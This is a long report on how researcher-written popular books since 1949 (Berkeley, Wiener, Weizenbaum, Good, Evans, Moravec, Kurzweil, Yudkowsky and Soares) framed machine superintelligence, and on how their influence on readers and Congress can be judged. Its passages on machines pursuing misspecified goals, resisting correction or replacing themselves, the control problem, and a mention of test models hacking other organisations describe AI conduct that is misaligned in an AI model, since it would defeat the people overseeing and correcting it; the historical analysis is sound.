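# How researcher-written popular books have framed machine superintelligence for the public

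## What these books are and how their influence can be judged

Since 1949, people who build thinking machines, or study what such machines might do, have written books for general readers about what happens if machines surpass human intelligence. Some expected a helper or an heir to humanity, others expected a disaster, and a few dismissed the prospect as a fantasy. Their books belong to popular science, the genre in which specialists write for people outside their field. But they describe a machine that did not exist when they were written, whereas a popular book on genes or black holes explains something scientists have already studied.

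In January 2026 Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) at a House hearing and recommended it. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent machine built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Sherman's post about the hearing, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter *AI #151*, is mostly about chip sales to China and ends with the book's title.

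The hearing alone doesn't show whether the book influenced Congress, because Sherman had been giving much the same warning for two decades. *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (Congressman Brad Sherman's office, 2026) contains a speech in which he quotes himself telling the graduates of 2005 that engineers were "roughly three decades away" from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. The book may have sharpened his view, or it may have just helped him illustrate a view he already held.

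### Superintelligence and the people who write about it

Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess engine doesn't qualify, because it beats humans only at chess. Authors define the threshold differently. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal site Lawfare, AI policy writer Jakub Kraus (2025) quotes two of their definitions. One is a machine better than "every human at almost every mental task"; the other, for an advanced stage, is a machine "smarter than humanity collectively". A machine could meet the first definition but not the second if it outdid any single scientist but not all the world's laboratories working together. Both definitions differ from artificial general intelligence, a loose term for a machine with a wide range of human-level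 abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that term because people disagree so much about its meaning.

A researcher-author is someone who works on AI, or on the theory of its risks, and writes a book for general readers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, clearly fits this definition, but several of the best-known authors are harder to classify.

Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), is a philosopher and is not known for building AI systems. He counts as a researcher here because he studies the theory of AI risk, much of which is philosophical. Max Tegmark was a physicist for most of his career and moved into AI research around the time he wrote *Life 3.0* (2017). He counts too, though the book is a newcomer's account of the field. Tegmark also campaigns, and *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan,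 2026) lists him among the speakers for a closed briefing in September 2026, nine years after the book. If that briefing left a senator worried, the effect should be attributed to Tegmark in person rather than to *Life 3.0*.

Yudkowsky holds no academic post. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and has spent his working life there studying how an advanced AI might go wrong. Defining researchers by university position would exclude him and much of the early work on the subject, so the definition has to rest on the work they do. Ray Kurzweil is the hardest of the four to classify. He invented machines that read print aloud and recognised speech, which is plainly AI work, but he is famous as an author for his long-range forecasts, and skill at making a machine read is not obviously skill at predicting the 2040s. He counts as a researcher, but that alone does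 not establish his expertise on the question his book addresses.

This report excludes journalists' books. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book and about much the same danger. But journalists choose among other people's accounts of the problem, so including their books would blur what researchers themselves chose to tell the public. Because Barrat's readers and Bostrom's overlapped, the exclusion does omit a possible source of people's worry about superintelligence in 2015.

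### What a frame is

Comparing books written decades apart requires looking for the same things in each. Communication scholars look for frames. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives one of the field's most cited definitions: to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In his example, American reporters covering foreign news during the cold war picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

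A text need not perform all four framing functions. An author can write at length about a runaway machine without proposing a remedy. Such an omission is worth recording because Entman holds that omissions can guide an audience as much as what the text includes.

Most of the special terms in these books do one of the four jobs. "Existential risk" defines a problem, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Several other terms concern causes. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, so capability rises very fast. The singularity is the moment after which machine-driven change is said to be too fast for people to foresee. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the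 claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek survival, resources and freedom from interference.

The books discuss remedies in terms of the control problem, which is how people can keep a machine more capable than themselves acting as they want, and alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. The hopeful books also present mind uploading, or copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, as a remedy for death. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for books that promise machine transcendence and immortality in the pattern of religious apocalypse.

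To show how framing can affect readers, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people and the gamble as offering a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the safe one. When the safe programme's same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent chose it.

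That is a large effect, but the subjects were choosing between a few sentences about an invented disease. Someone who buys a book on superintelligence has usually heard other opinions and had some reason to buy it. Entman writes that salience depends on what the reader already believes as well as on the text, so finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" any influence on its audience. Readers can remember a passing remark that suits their existing ideas and fail to take in a point repeated in every chapter. Claes de Vreese, in *News framing*, separates frame-building, which is how a frame comes about, from frame-setting, which is how it interacts with what the audience already thinks. Close reading of books provides good evidence about frame-building but very poor evidence about frame-setting.

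### Two accounts of popular science

Many claims about a book's influence rest on an old view of popular science, in which scientists establish the facts, somebody puts them into simple words, and the public absorbs them. The sociologist Richard Whitley co-edited *Expository Science* (1985), which set out to question this view. The reading notes *Popularization* (2023) quote him describing the audience it assumes as "large, diffuse, undifferentiated and passive". Gitte Meyer, of Copenhagen Business School, traces the same habit in science communication generally, which people have treated for centuries as a form of teaching. Teaching assumes that pupils lack knowledge, which is acceptable in a classroom, but making the same assumption in a democratic argument means treating everyone who disagrees as slow to learn.

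A reader who rejects a book on superintelligence may have understood it perfectly well. Lecture notes from NYU describe a common counterexample to the idea that people distrust experts only out of ignorance, the case of British sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident. Government scientists told the farmers about radioactive contamination on their land, but the farmers did not trust them because officials had a history of errors and cover-ups. The farmers also suspected that some of the radiation came from the nearby Sellafield plant, which had caught fire in 1957, and later studies indicated that about half of it had not come from Chernobyl. The scientists had also ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep behave.

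In a 1990 article, the sociologist of science Stephen Hilgartner made the sharpest criticism of the old picture, which treats any difference between genuine and popularised science as a distortion or degradation of an original truth. According to one reader's summary, *Hilgartner. (1990) The dominant view of popularization* (2008), he argues that the split between the two is a false binary. A second summary, *S. Hillgartner* (2010), explains that the old picture gives scientists the authority to rule that one popular account is a fair simplification and another a corruption, so popularisation serves the experts as well as the public.

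Books on superintelligence barely fit the two-stage story, in which researchers establish findings and popular books then simplify them. Often there was no settled body of findings to simplify. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was itself a main statement of the theory, and researchers cited it as one. Besides laypeople, the readers of such books included students choosing a career, engineers and donors. A researcher who persuades the public that superintelligence is the great problem of the century also raises the standing of people who study it, and researchers who dismiss the idea as science fiction are seeking authority too.

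Hilgartner's criticism explains why experts might gain from a frame, which has no bearing on whether the frame is accurate. For example, the nuclear weapons that physicists warned about were real, even though the warnings gave those physicists public authority.

### Four grades of influence

"Influential" covers everything from a namecheck to a new law. It helps to separate four grades of evidence, the weakest first.

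1. Mention: someone with power or a large audience names the book.
2. Reuse: someone repeats the book's argument, with or without naming it.
3. Credit: a decision-maker states that the book changed their mind or prompted them to act.
4. Changed decision: a decision comes out differently from how it would have without the book, and the evidence rules out the rival causes.

A politician's mention of a book is weak evidence that the book influenced policy. In 2015 John Duncan, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, cited John Mueller's *Overblown*, a book on exaggerated threats from terrorism, at another House hearing. The Cato Institute (2015) filed the video under its media highlights as *Congressman John Duncan (R-TN) cites John Mueller's book "Overblown"*. Few people would conclude from that clip that American counter-terrorism policy had changed. Such clips are also a biased sample, because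 a book's admirers save them and nobody saves the far more numerous hearings in which the book goes unmentioned.

Reuse is harder to establish than it looks, but Entman's four parts help test for it. Sherman took up the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but kept his own frame. He shares their problem, the end of humanity, but differs on its cause and remedy. He worries about self-awareness, whereas they argue, in Kraus's account, that training a machine to succeed already trains it to pursue goals, with no special feelings required. They want a treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Sherman told the UCLA graduates that he wants research on a "small box on top of the big box", a monitor that would detect and prevent ambition and survival instinct in an AI. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), offered that same month, proposed that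 the government work with AI companies on research of this kind.

Even when an argument in a book closely matches one in a speech the following year, the speaker may have picked it up from a podcast or a colleague. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyses 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023, and millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It describes frames circulating among professionals, journalists and the public, who contest them as they spread, including over whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

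A politician crediting a book is better evidence, because it comes from the person who made the decision, but it is still testimony. Politicians can have other reasons to cite a book, such as looking well read or borrowing an expert's authority for something they already meant to do, and people remember their own changes of mind badly. They can also fail to mention a book that did influence them. Sherman's testimony is evidence against the book's influence, since he dates his concern to 2005.

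Showing that a book changed a decision requires a comparison with what would have happened without the book, and in Congress in 2025 and 2026 there were many other possible causes. At a hearing in June 2025, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, a member played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn about rogue AI (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). In an August 2026 letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) demanded hearings with the heads of AI companies, citing hacks of other organisations by test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A month later, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported alarm among members after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. Anyone trying to trace a bill from that autumn to a book would first have to account for these other influences.

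Few books on any subject will pass that test, and failing it is weak evidence that a book had no influence. Books may matter more for agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues people or governments pay attention to rather than what they decide. A book could have a large influence of this kind without any visible effect on legislation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

We can learn from the texts which frame each author chose and when, and therefore who put an idea into print first, but not how the books affected readers. For older books, such as those by scientists on pesticides or nuclear weapons, historians can sometimes trace a book's influence on a decision, because the events are over and the archives are often open. But these cases are a biased sample, because people remember the books that seemed to have an influence.

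Policy documents give names and dates, so they can show that a book was mentioned and sometimes that it was credited, but they record what officials chose to make public. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post of January 2026, the writer had an AI model research every member of Congress. The post reports about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously and 151 for whom the model found no substantial quotes on AI. The writer admits that the scoring was rough. A commenter who works in policy raised the more basic problem that a politician can sincerely voice concern about an issue and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

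Polls can show how many people worry about superintelligence and whether the number is rising, but pollsters seldom ask what respondents have read. Even when they do, the respondents chose their own books, and people already worried about AI are more likely to pick up a book about its dangers. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the reading at random, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the text. However, participants usually read only a page or two, and researchers usually ask for their opinions a few minutes later.

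## The early books, 1949 to 1979: machines that need supervision

Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* in 1949, when hardly anyone had seen a computer. In it he explained the few then running, including a machine at Harvard that took three-tenths of a second to add two 23-digit numbers. He had spent ten months in the Harvard laboratory, and The Online Books Page lists him as a co-founder, in 1947, of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's professional society.

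Berkeley argues briefly that machines can think. Nobody can watch a living brain think, so he defines thinking by behaviour. A person who adds 12 and 8 is thinking, and so is one who reads a signpost and picks a road. Computers can also calculate and choose, so by this definition they think. A machine can meet the definition without being anywhere near as intelligent as a person.

His last chapter is about social control. He retells *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1921 play in which artificial workers kill every human but one, and asks how much of each is fact. He doubts that machines would become dangerous of their own free will, and thinks the danger comes when "antisocial human beings" get access to the controls. The harms he expects are physical danger and unemployment.

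Most of Berkeley's remedies are institutional. At home, he proposes private ownership under public regulation, with the Department of Defense in charge of guided missiles. Abroad, a United Nations agency would inspect weapons factories and the problems scientists were solving on giant brains, since a computer can help design a weapon of mass destruction. Society would share the profits of automation with the inventors. He then calls the scheme "glaringly impractical", because people are not reasonable, and turns to curing prejudice. He ends by asking for a public body that would combine commissions on atomic energy and mental health with, among other things, a "Robot Machine Commission".

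Others were already imagining machines in control. Time's *The Thinking Machine*, under the heading "Ruler or Tool?", raised the possibility that people might end up doing simple jobs in the service of machines while their brains shrank. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Berkeley was therefore choosing one of several available frames when he blamed human misuse. That frame suited his politics, which included campaigning against nuclear war. The historian Bernadette Longo's study of him, *On the Procrustean Bed* (2013), focuses on the social responsibility of people who work with computers.

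The publisher printed the book a second time in February 1950, about eight months after Berkeley dated his preface, so the first printing probably sold well, whatever its size. It is unclear how many buyers read the last chapter, since Berkeley told anyone who found it out of place in a scientific book to skip it.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and afterwards refused all military research. He coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and wrote a technical book under that title in 1948. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) retold it for general readers without the mathematics. Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint, writes that Wiener found an audience among the educated public while most of his scientific colleagues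 thought him an eccentric at best.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener discusses a review of *Cybernetics* that a Dominican friar named Dubarle published in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would collect data on markets and opinion, predict what people would do, and let the state beat every other player in the game of politics. Wiener quotes him at length but disagrees about the danger, arguing that such a machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. Like Berkeley, he worries that a group of people might well use it to control everyone else.

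Wiener's book changed somewhat between editions. In 1950 he presented it as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" by, among others, fascists and strong men in business. For the 1954 edition, which was reprinted in 1989, he reorganised it around a theme from physics, and much of the criticism of American government and business disappeared. Heims connects the change with the anti-communist politics of the time.

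Later writers on AI remember the passage taken from a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. An old couple own a monkey's paw that grants wishes, and they wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that he has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200 in sympathy.

In the 1954 text, Wiener uses folk tales to sort decision-making machines into two types. A machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, like the monkey's paw. A machine that can learn is like the djinni in the bottle and need not decide as its owners would have. In his example, a chess-playing machine that learns may turn "without notice" into a machine doing an entirely different task if its designers do not build in the rules of chess as fixed constraints.

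Ten years later Wiener had changed his mind about the two types. Arthur Samuel of IBM had by then written a checkers program that improved with experience, and in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) Wiener expected learning machines in particular to be as literal-minded as the paw. He argued, roughly, that a learning machine adjusts its conduct to do better by a measure of success that its designers have to write down. The designers will leave out things they care about, often because those things seem too obvious to mention, and the machine will give them no weight. If they train it to win a war game, it will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless they have included survival in the definition of victory. Wiener had a real case in mind, because he suspected that both the United States and Russia were considering using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear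 weapons.

Wiener says people usually notice and correct such mistakes because they check partial results as they go and turn back in time. The risk rises when the checking happens inside the machine and nobody can inspect it until the goal is reached. He would not have wanted to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. He also distrusted fail-safe devices, which are meant to make a machine break down harmlessly, because engineers can design them only against dangers they have already recognised.

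None of this requires a superintelligent machine. Wiener thought the computers of 1964 were far inferior to the brain, and estimated that one matching it would fill at least a large office building. Stuart Russell later applied the argument to machines far more capable than people. The psychologist Steven Pinker also reads the djinni passage as a warning about what researchers now call value alignment.

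Wiener also writes that a goal-seeking mechanism "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to. This warning applies to a clever machine better than the story does. A machine that understood ordinary speech would know that the couple wanted their son alive, so it would not be literal-minded, but it could still have been built to pursue something else.

His remedy was to keep people involved. He wanted an expert translator to correct a translating machine's work, and a doctor to complete any diagnosis a medical machine began. He reserved his anger for "gadget worshipers", the executives and officials who like machines partly because they can blame a machine for a terrible decision.

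### Work that machines should not do

Wiener assigned to people the parts of a job that machines did badly. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, went further in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that people should keep doing some work even if a machine could do it well.

In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's typed remarks into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, including his secretary, who had watched him work on it and still asked him to leave the room while she typed. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients.

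Berkeley had looked forward to such a machine in 1949. His "psychological trainer" would show films to a neurotic patient, who would respond by pressing buttons marked "Yes" or "It depends" and might be franker with it than with a physician. It would let doctors treat many more people. Weizenbaum thought therapy depends on one person's respect for and understanding of another, so handing it to a machine would be wrong even if the patients got better. He also objected to speech recognition research, partly because it would make listening to other people's telephone calls cheap.

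Weizenbaum argues that people give up their judgement because they believe human reason is nothing more than calculation. This can happen without any machine surpassing its makers. He wants scientists to refuse certain projects. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review and feared that such vague moralising would invite authoritarian control of research. He had a point about the vagueness, because someone has to decide which projects offend human dignity, and Weizenbaum relied a good deal on his readers sharing his disgust. Heims was kinder and counted Weizenbaum among the writers who continued Wiener's work.

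### Good's intelligence explosion

Berkeley, Wiener and Weizenbaum all worried about machines more limited than people. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked what would happen if the machines were better. His best-known statement of the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper in a technical annual and mostly a theory of how the brain works. The argument itself takes up one paragraph:

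1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

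The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption, as the usual objection to the argument shows. Good also had to assume that somebody can build such a machine, which does not follow from the definition. He thought it "more probable than not" that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

James Barrat, in an extract from *Our Final Invention* on Gizmodo, complains that people who quote Good's paragraph nearly always cut the proviso about docility. They also omit the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Readers therefore see Good's forecast without his hope that the machine will save humanity or his condition that it be docile. The condition is odd, because people would need a docile machine before they could trust its advice on keeping machines docile.

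The usual objection to Good's argument is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, but each design takes twice as long as the one before, starting at one month, ten generations take about 85 years. The tenth successor is then only 2.6 times as capable as the original machine. Each machine has designed a better one, as Good said it could, without causing an intelligence explosion.

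The reply is that the designers improve too. If each design takes half as long as the last, the same ten generations are finished within two months. An explosion depends on the machine's ability growing faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and Good's paragraph does not settle whether it would.

Three years earlier, Good (1962) had gone into more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would then cost only a small percentage extra. People could educate this baby Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good reasoned from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only the last million or so on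 creatures in human form. If engineering is similar, difficulty doesn't rise steeply around the human level. But natural selection works very differently from a design laboratory, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

Good also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because any brain above a certain size becomes unmanageable, as big companies do. He thought it more likely that human brains stopped growing because a larger head would make people top-heavy and smaller nerve cells would be too noisy. Neither limit applies to a machine, and he called it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he suggested, specially bred human geniuses might find a way through it. An editor added that some problems, such as psychical research, might defeat even a very good machine for a long time.

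This answers the worry that improvement will hit a ceiling better than the worry that it will be slow. Still, by "explosive" Good meant only faster than anything that had yet happened in any science, so his conclusion would stand even if progress levelled off well above the human level. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### From Good to Christopher Evans

In 1979 Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory, published *The Mighty Micro*, a book about the microchip and the next twenty years. One of its subjects was what Good had called the ultra-intelligent machine, and the book brought that idea to the mass market. According to The Independent's *Forgotten authors No.51*, the book became a six-part television series, and Evans died before the series was broadcast. It ran between October and December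 1979 on ITV, one of only three channels in Britain at the time, according to the wiki biography *Christopher Evans (computer scientist)*.

Good had introduced the intelligence explosion to a wider readership in 1962, before he wrote the technical paper usually cited for it. His essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of unfinished ideas that readers could follow without specialist training. Evans worked in the same small British computing community and could have picked up the idea from the anthology, the paper or a conversation.

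Much of this may not have reached his public. The Centre for Computing History's note on the 1980 paperback lists his predictions that by 2001 a whole library would fit in the space of one book, and that people would work a 20-hour week and retire at fifty. On the back cover of the American paperback, reproduced in Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)*, the publisher promised readers a transformed daily life, including a pocket diagnostic aid for doctors. A 1981 newspaper review in the New Zealand archive Papers Past mentions super-intelligent computers once, in a list between early retirement and the spread of information. The reviewer took the main message to be that people should expect rapid change. Television viewers and paperback buyers may well have come across the ultra-intelligent machine, but these sources suggest that the publisher and the reviewer both presented the book as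 being about chips and leisure.

### Extinction, in passing

All of these authors except Weizenbaum and Evans plainly discussed the end of humanity, though seldom as something machines would bring about. Berkeley reminded his readers of the dinosaurs and wrote that existing weapons could kill most of the people on earth in a day or two. The computer's role, in his account, was to help design and aim those weapons. Wiener wrote that no fail-safe device would catch a "remote but terminal" danger to the human race. Two pages later he named overpopulation as by far the most serious danger of the moment.

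Good came much closer to the later frame, but in a research report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he opened his famous paper with the opposite emphasis, that people needed the machine to survive. Vernor Vinge later complained, in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. That is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper, but a little hard on Good, who had named the worst of those consequences in 1959.

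The ideas needed for the later argument were available by the mid-1960s, but in separate works. Wiener had explained how a machine could pursue the wrong goal, though the machines he described were weak. Good described enormously powerful machines but wrote only a sentence or two about their goals.

Turing and Wiener wrote little about machines that resist correction. Turing imagined people turning off the power at strategic moments, and Wiener wanted a handle in the car; both assumed that these controls would work. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. Later theorists would recognise this as instrumental convergence, but Good saw it as an obstacle to progress and proposed letting the machine enlarge itself instead.

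Good was just as relaxed about competition between countries, the subject of Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation* (1983). If America and Russia each built a machine, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together.

The early authors did not offer their readers eternal life either. Wiener describes a dinner at which a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, talked about curing old age and putting off death indefinitely. He took the idea seriously and found it terrifying. He thought that humanity could not survive long if nobody died, and that doctors would have to decide whose life to end.

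## Books since 1988 that present machines as humanity's heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec offered readers the prospect of endless life, which had terrified Wiener. Moravec ran the mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and knew how bad robots were. Early ones with cameras and arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He still expected machines to match people within about forty years and then surpass them, and he welcomed this.

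Moravec (1991) argues in *The Universal Robot*, an essay that covers much of the same ground as the book, that people have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language and books, and it already holds far more information than DNA and changes much faster. An intelligent robot would let culture carry on without biology, so Moravec calls such machines "the children of our minds". In *Robot*, his second book for general readers, Moravec (1999) forecasts machines as intelligent as people by 2040 and more intelligent by 2050, and welcomes them as our evolutionary heirs.

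In the 1991 essay, people stay on Earth in a nature preserve that the machines subsidise from space. Anyone who finds this humiliating can upload their mind and join the machines. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of the patient's brain, writes a program that imitates it, and lets the patient compare the program with the original. Once they match, the surgeon switches the program on, cuts the layer away and starts on the next. The patient stays awake until the skull is empty, then opens their eyes in a new body.

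In Entman's terms, the problem in these books is biology, and its cause is that evolution fitted people for a life they no longer lead. "We have a Stone Age brain," Moravec told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, now in Elon University's collection of predictions. The moral judgement is that succession is good, and the remedy is to build the successors and perhaps become one. Moravec gives the control problem little attention. Geraci (2010) notes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Moravec thought "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it. Weizenbaum, who had wanted scientists to refuse certain projects, complained that *Mind Children* was dangerous.

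The idea still has followers. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley host telling his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The quote is one guest's paraphrase of the speech and may leave out some qualifications.

### From a retina to a date

Moravec's dates depend on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the version he used for *Robot*:

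1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. Moravec writes this as 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.
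4. Computers were doubling in power every year, so home computers should reach that figure before 2030.

Step 3 is the weak one, because nobody knows whether a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computation as a cubic centimetre of retina. By Moravec's own figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so counting neurons instead of measuring volume would cut the answer a hundredfold. If computers double in power every year, an error of that size moves the date by only about seven years, because it amounts to fewer than seven doublings.

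Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls how his forecasts had changed over thirty years:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second for a brain | What would supply them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
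| *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec had been more hopeful in a 1978 magazine essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He has a fair excuse for his first two dates, which depended on government spending that never came, though dates that keep receding usually count against a forecaster. Between the two books, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, but the date hardly moved because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected.

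In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec made a more cautious forecast than his own figures implied. He wrote that a brain was a million times as powerful as a typical personal computer, and that computers were doubling in power every year. At that rate, computers would close the gap in about twenty doublings, by 2019. He predicted it would take 30 or 40 years, which implies a doubling every eighteen months to two years.

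Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that mark in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintoshes, for about $6 million. His forecast for home computers was also about right on timing. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Nvidia rates it at about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though the card reaches that speed only on work that splits into many parallel pieces, and the buyer still needs a computer to put it in.

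### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of extrapolation into a general law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The law covers all evolution, from the first molecules to the internet. The later book divides history into six epochs, each building on the products of the last. People merge with their technology in the fifth, and intelligence spreads through the universe in the sixth.

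Kurzweil describes a different succession from Moravec's. Eden (2016) complains in *The Singularity Controversy* that "singularity" covers both machines that become superintelligent on their own and people who become superintelligent by merging with machines. Kurzweil means the second. In his account, humanity has no heirs in the strict sense, because the machines will be "indistinguishable from ourselves".

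The mathematics is in his appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The solution is exponential growth. He adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. He calls the result double exponential growth.

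The equations are correct, but their result depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which means that a unit of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much engineers already know. Anyone who thinks discoveries get harder to make will reject that assumption, and the same belief is the usual objection to Good's intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil's better argument is historical. In his *Scientific American* article "Merging of Mind and Machine", he writes that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he points out that computing had gone through four technologies before the microchip. If the trend survived those changes, it could survive the end of the microchip too.

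He fits a curve to the data, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 10^16 for 2023, which is Kurzweil's estimate for one brain and a hundred times Moravec's. It gives 10^26 for 2049, enough for ten billion brains by Kurzweil's estimate.

The famous date of 2045 comes from the main text, where Kurzweil expects that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second, which he equates with the brainpower of the whole human race. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so a year's spending would buy a billion times that much.

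Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he thought the change would be large enough by then to deserve the name. Nothing special happens to his curve that year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the singularity is named after the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it has gone to infinity. Kurzweil's function never breaks down. In his appendix, he shows that a slightly different equation, dW/dt = W², would reach infinity on a definite date, but he rejects it because finite resources are unlikely to produce infinite knowledge.

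His hardware forecast has failed so far. In his timeline in Computerwoche, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations a second by 2020, while the appendix gives a date of about 2023. After adjusting for inflation, the Nvidia card of 2025 delivers less than a hundredth of that per $1,000 in ordinary arithmetic. It is still several times short on Nvidia's most favorable figure, which counts very rough four-bit arithmetic. Starting from the formula's own value for 2000, the power that $1,000 buys has grown exponentially, doubling about every twenty months, but the double exponential formula needed it to double every year and then faster.

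The law has done worse outside computing. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, but they weren't. He also supports the law with a chart on which the major events of biology and technology come closer and closer together, and notes that fifteen lists by different people all show this pattern. But all the lists were compiled recently, and small events look large when they are recent.

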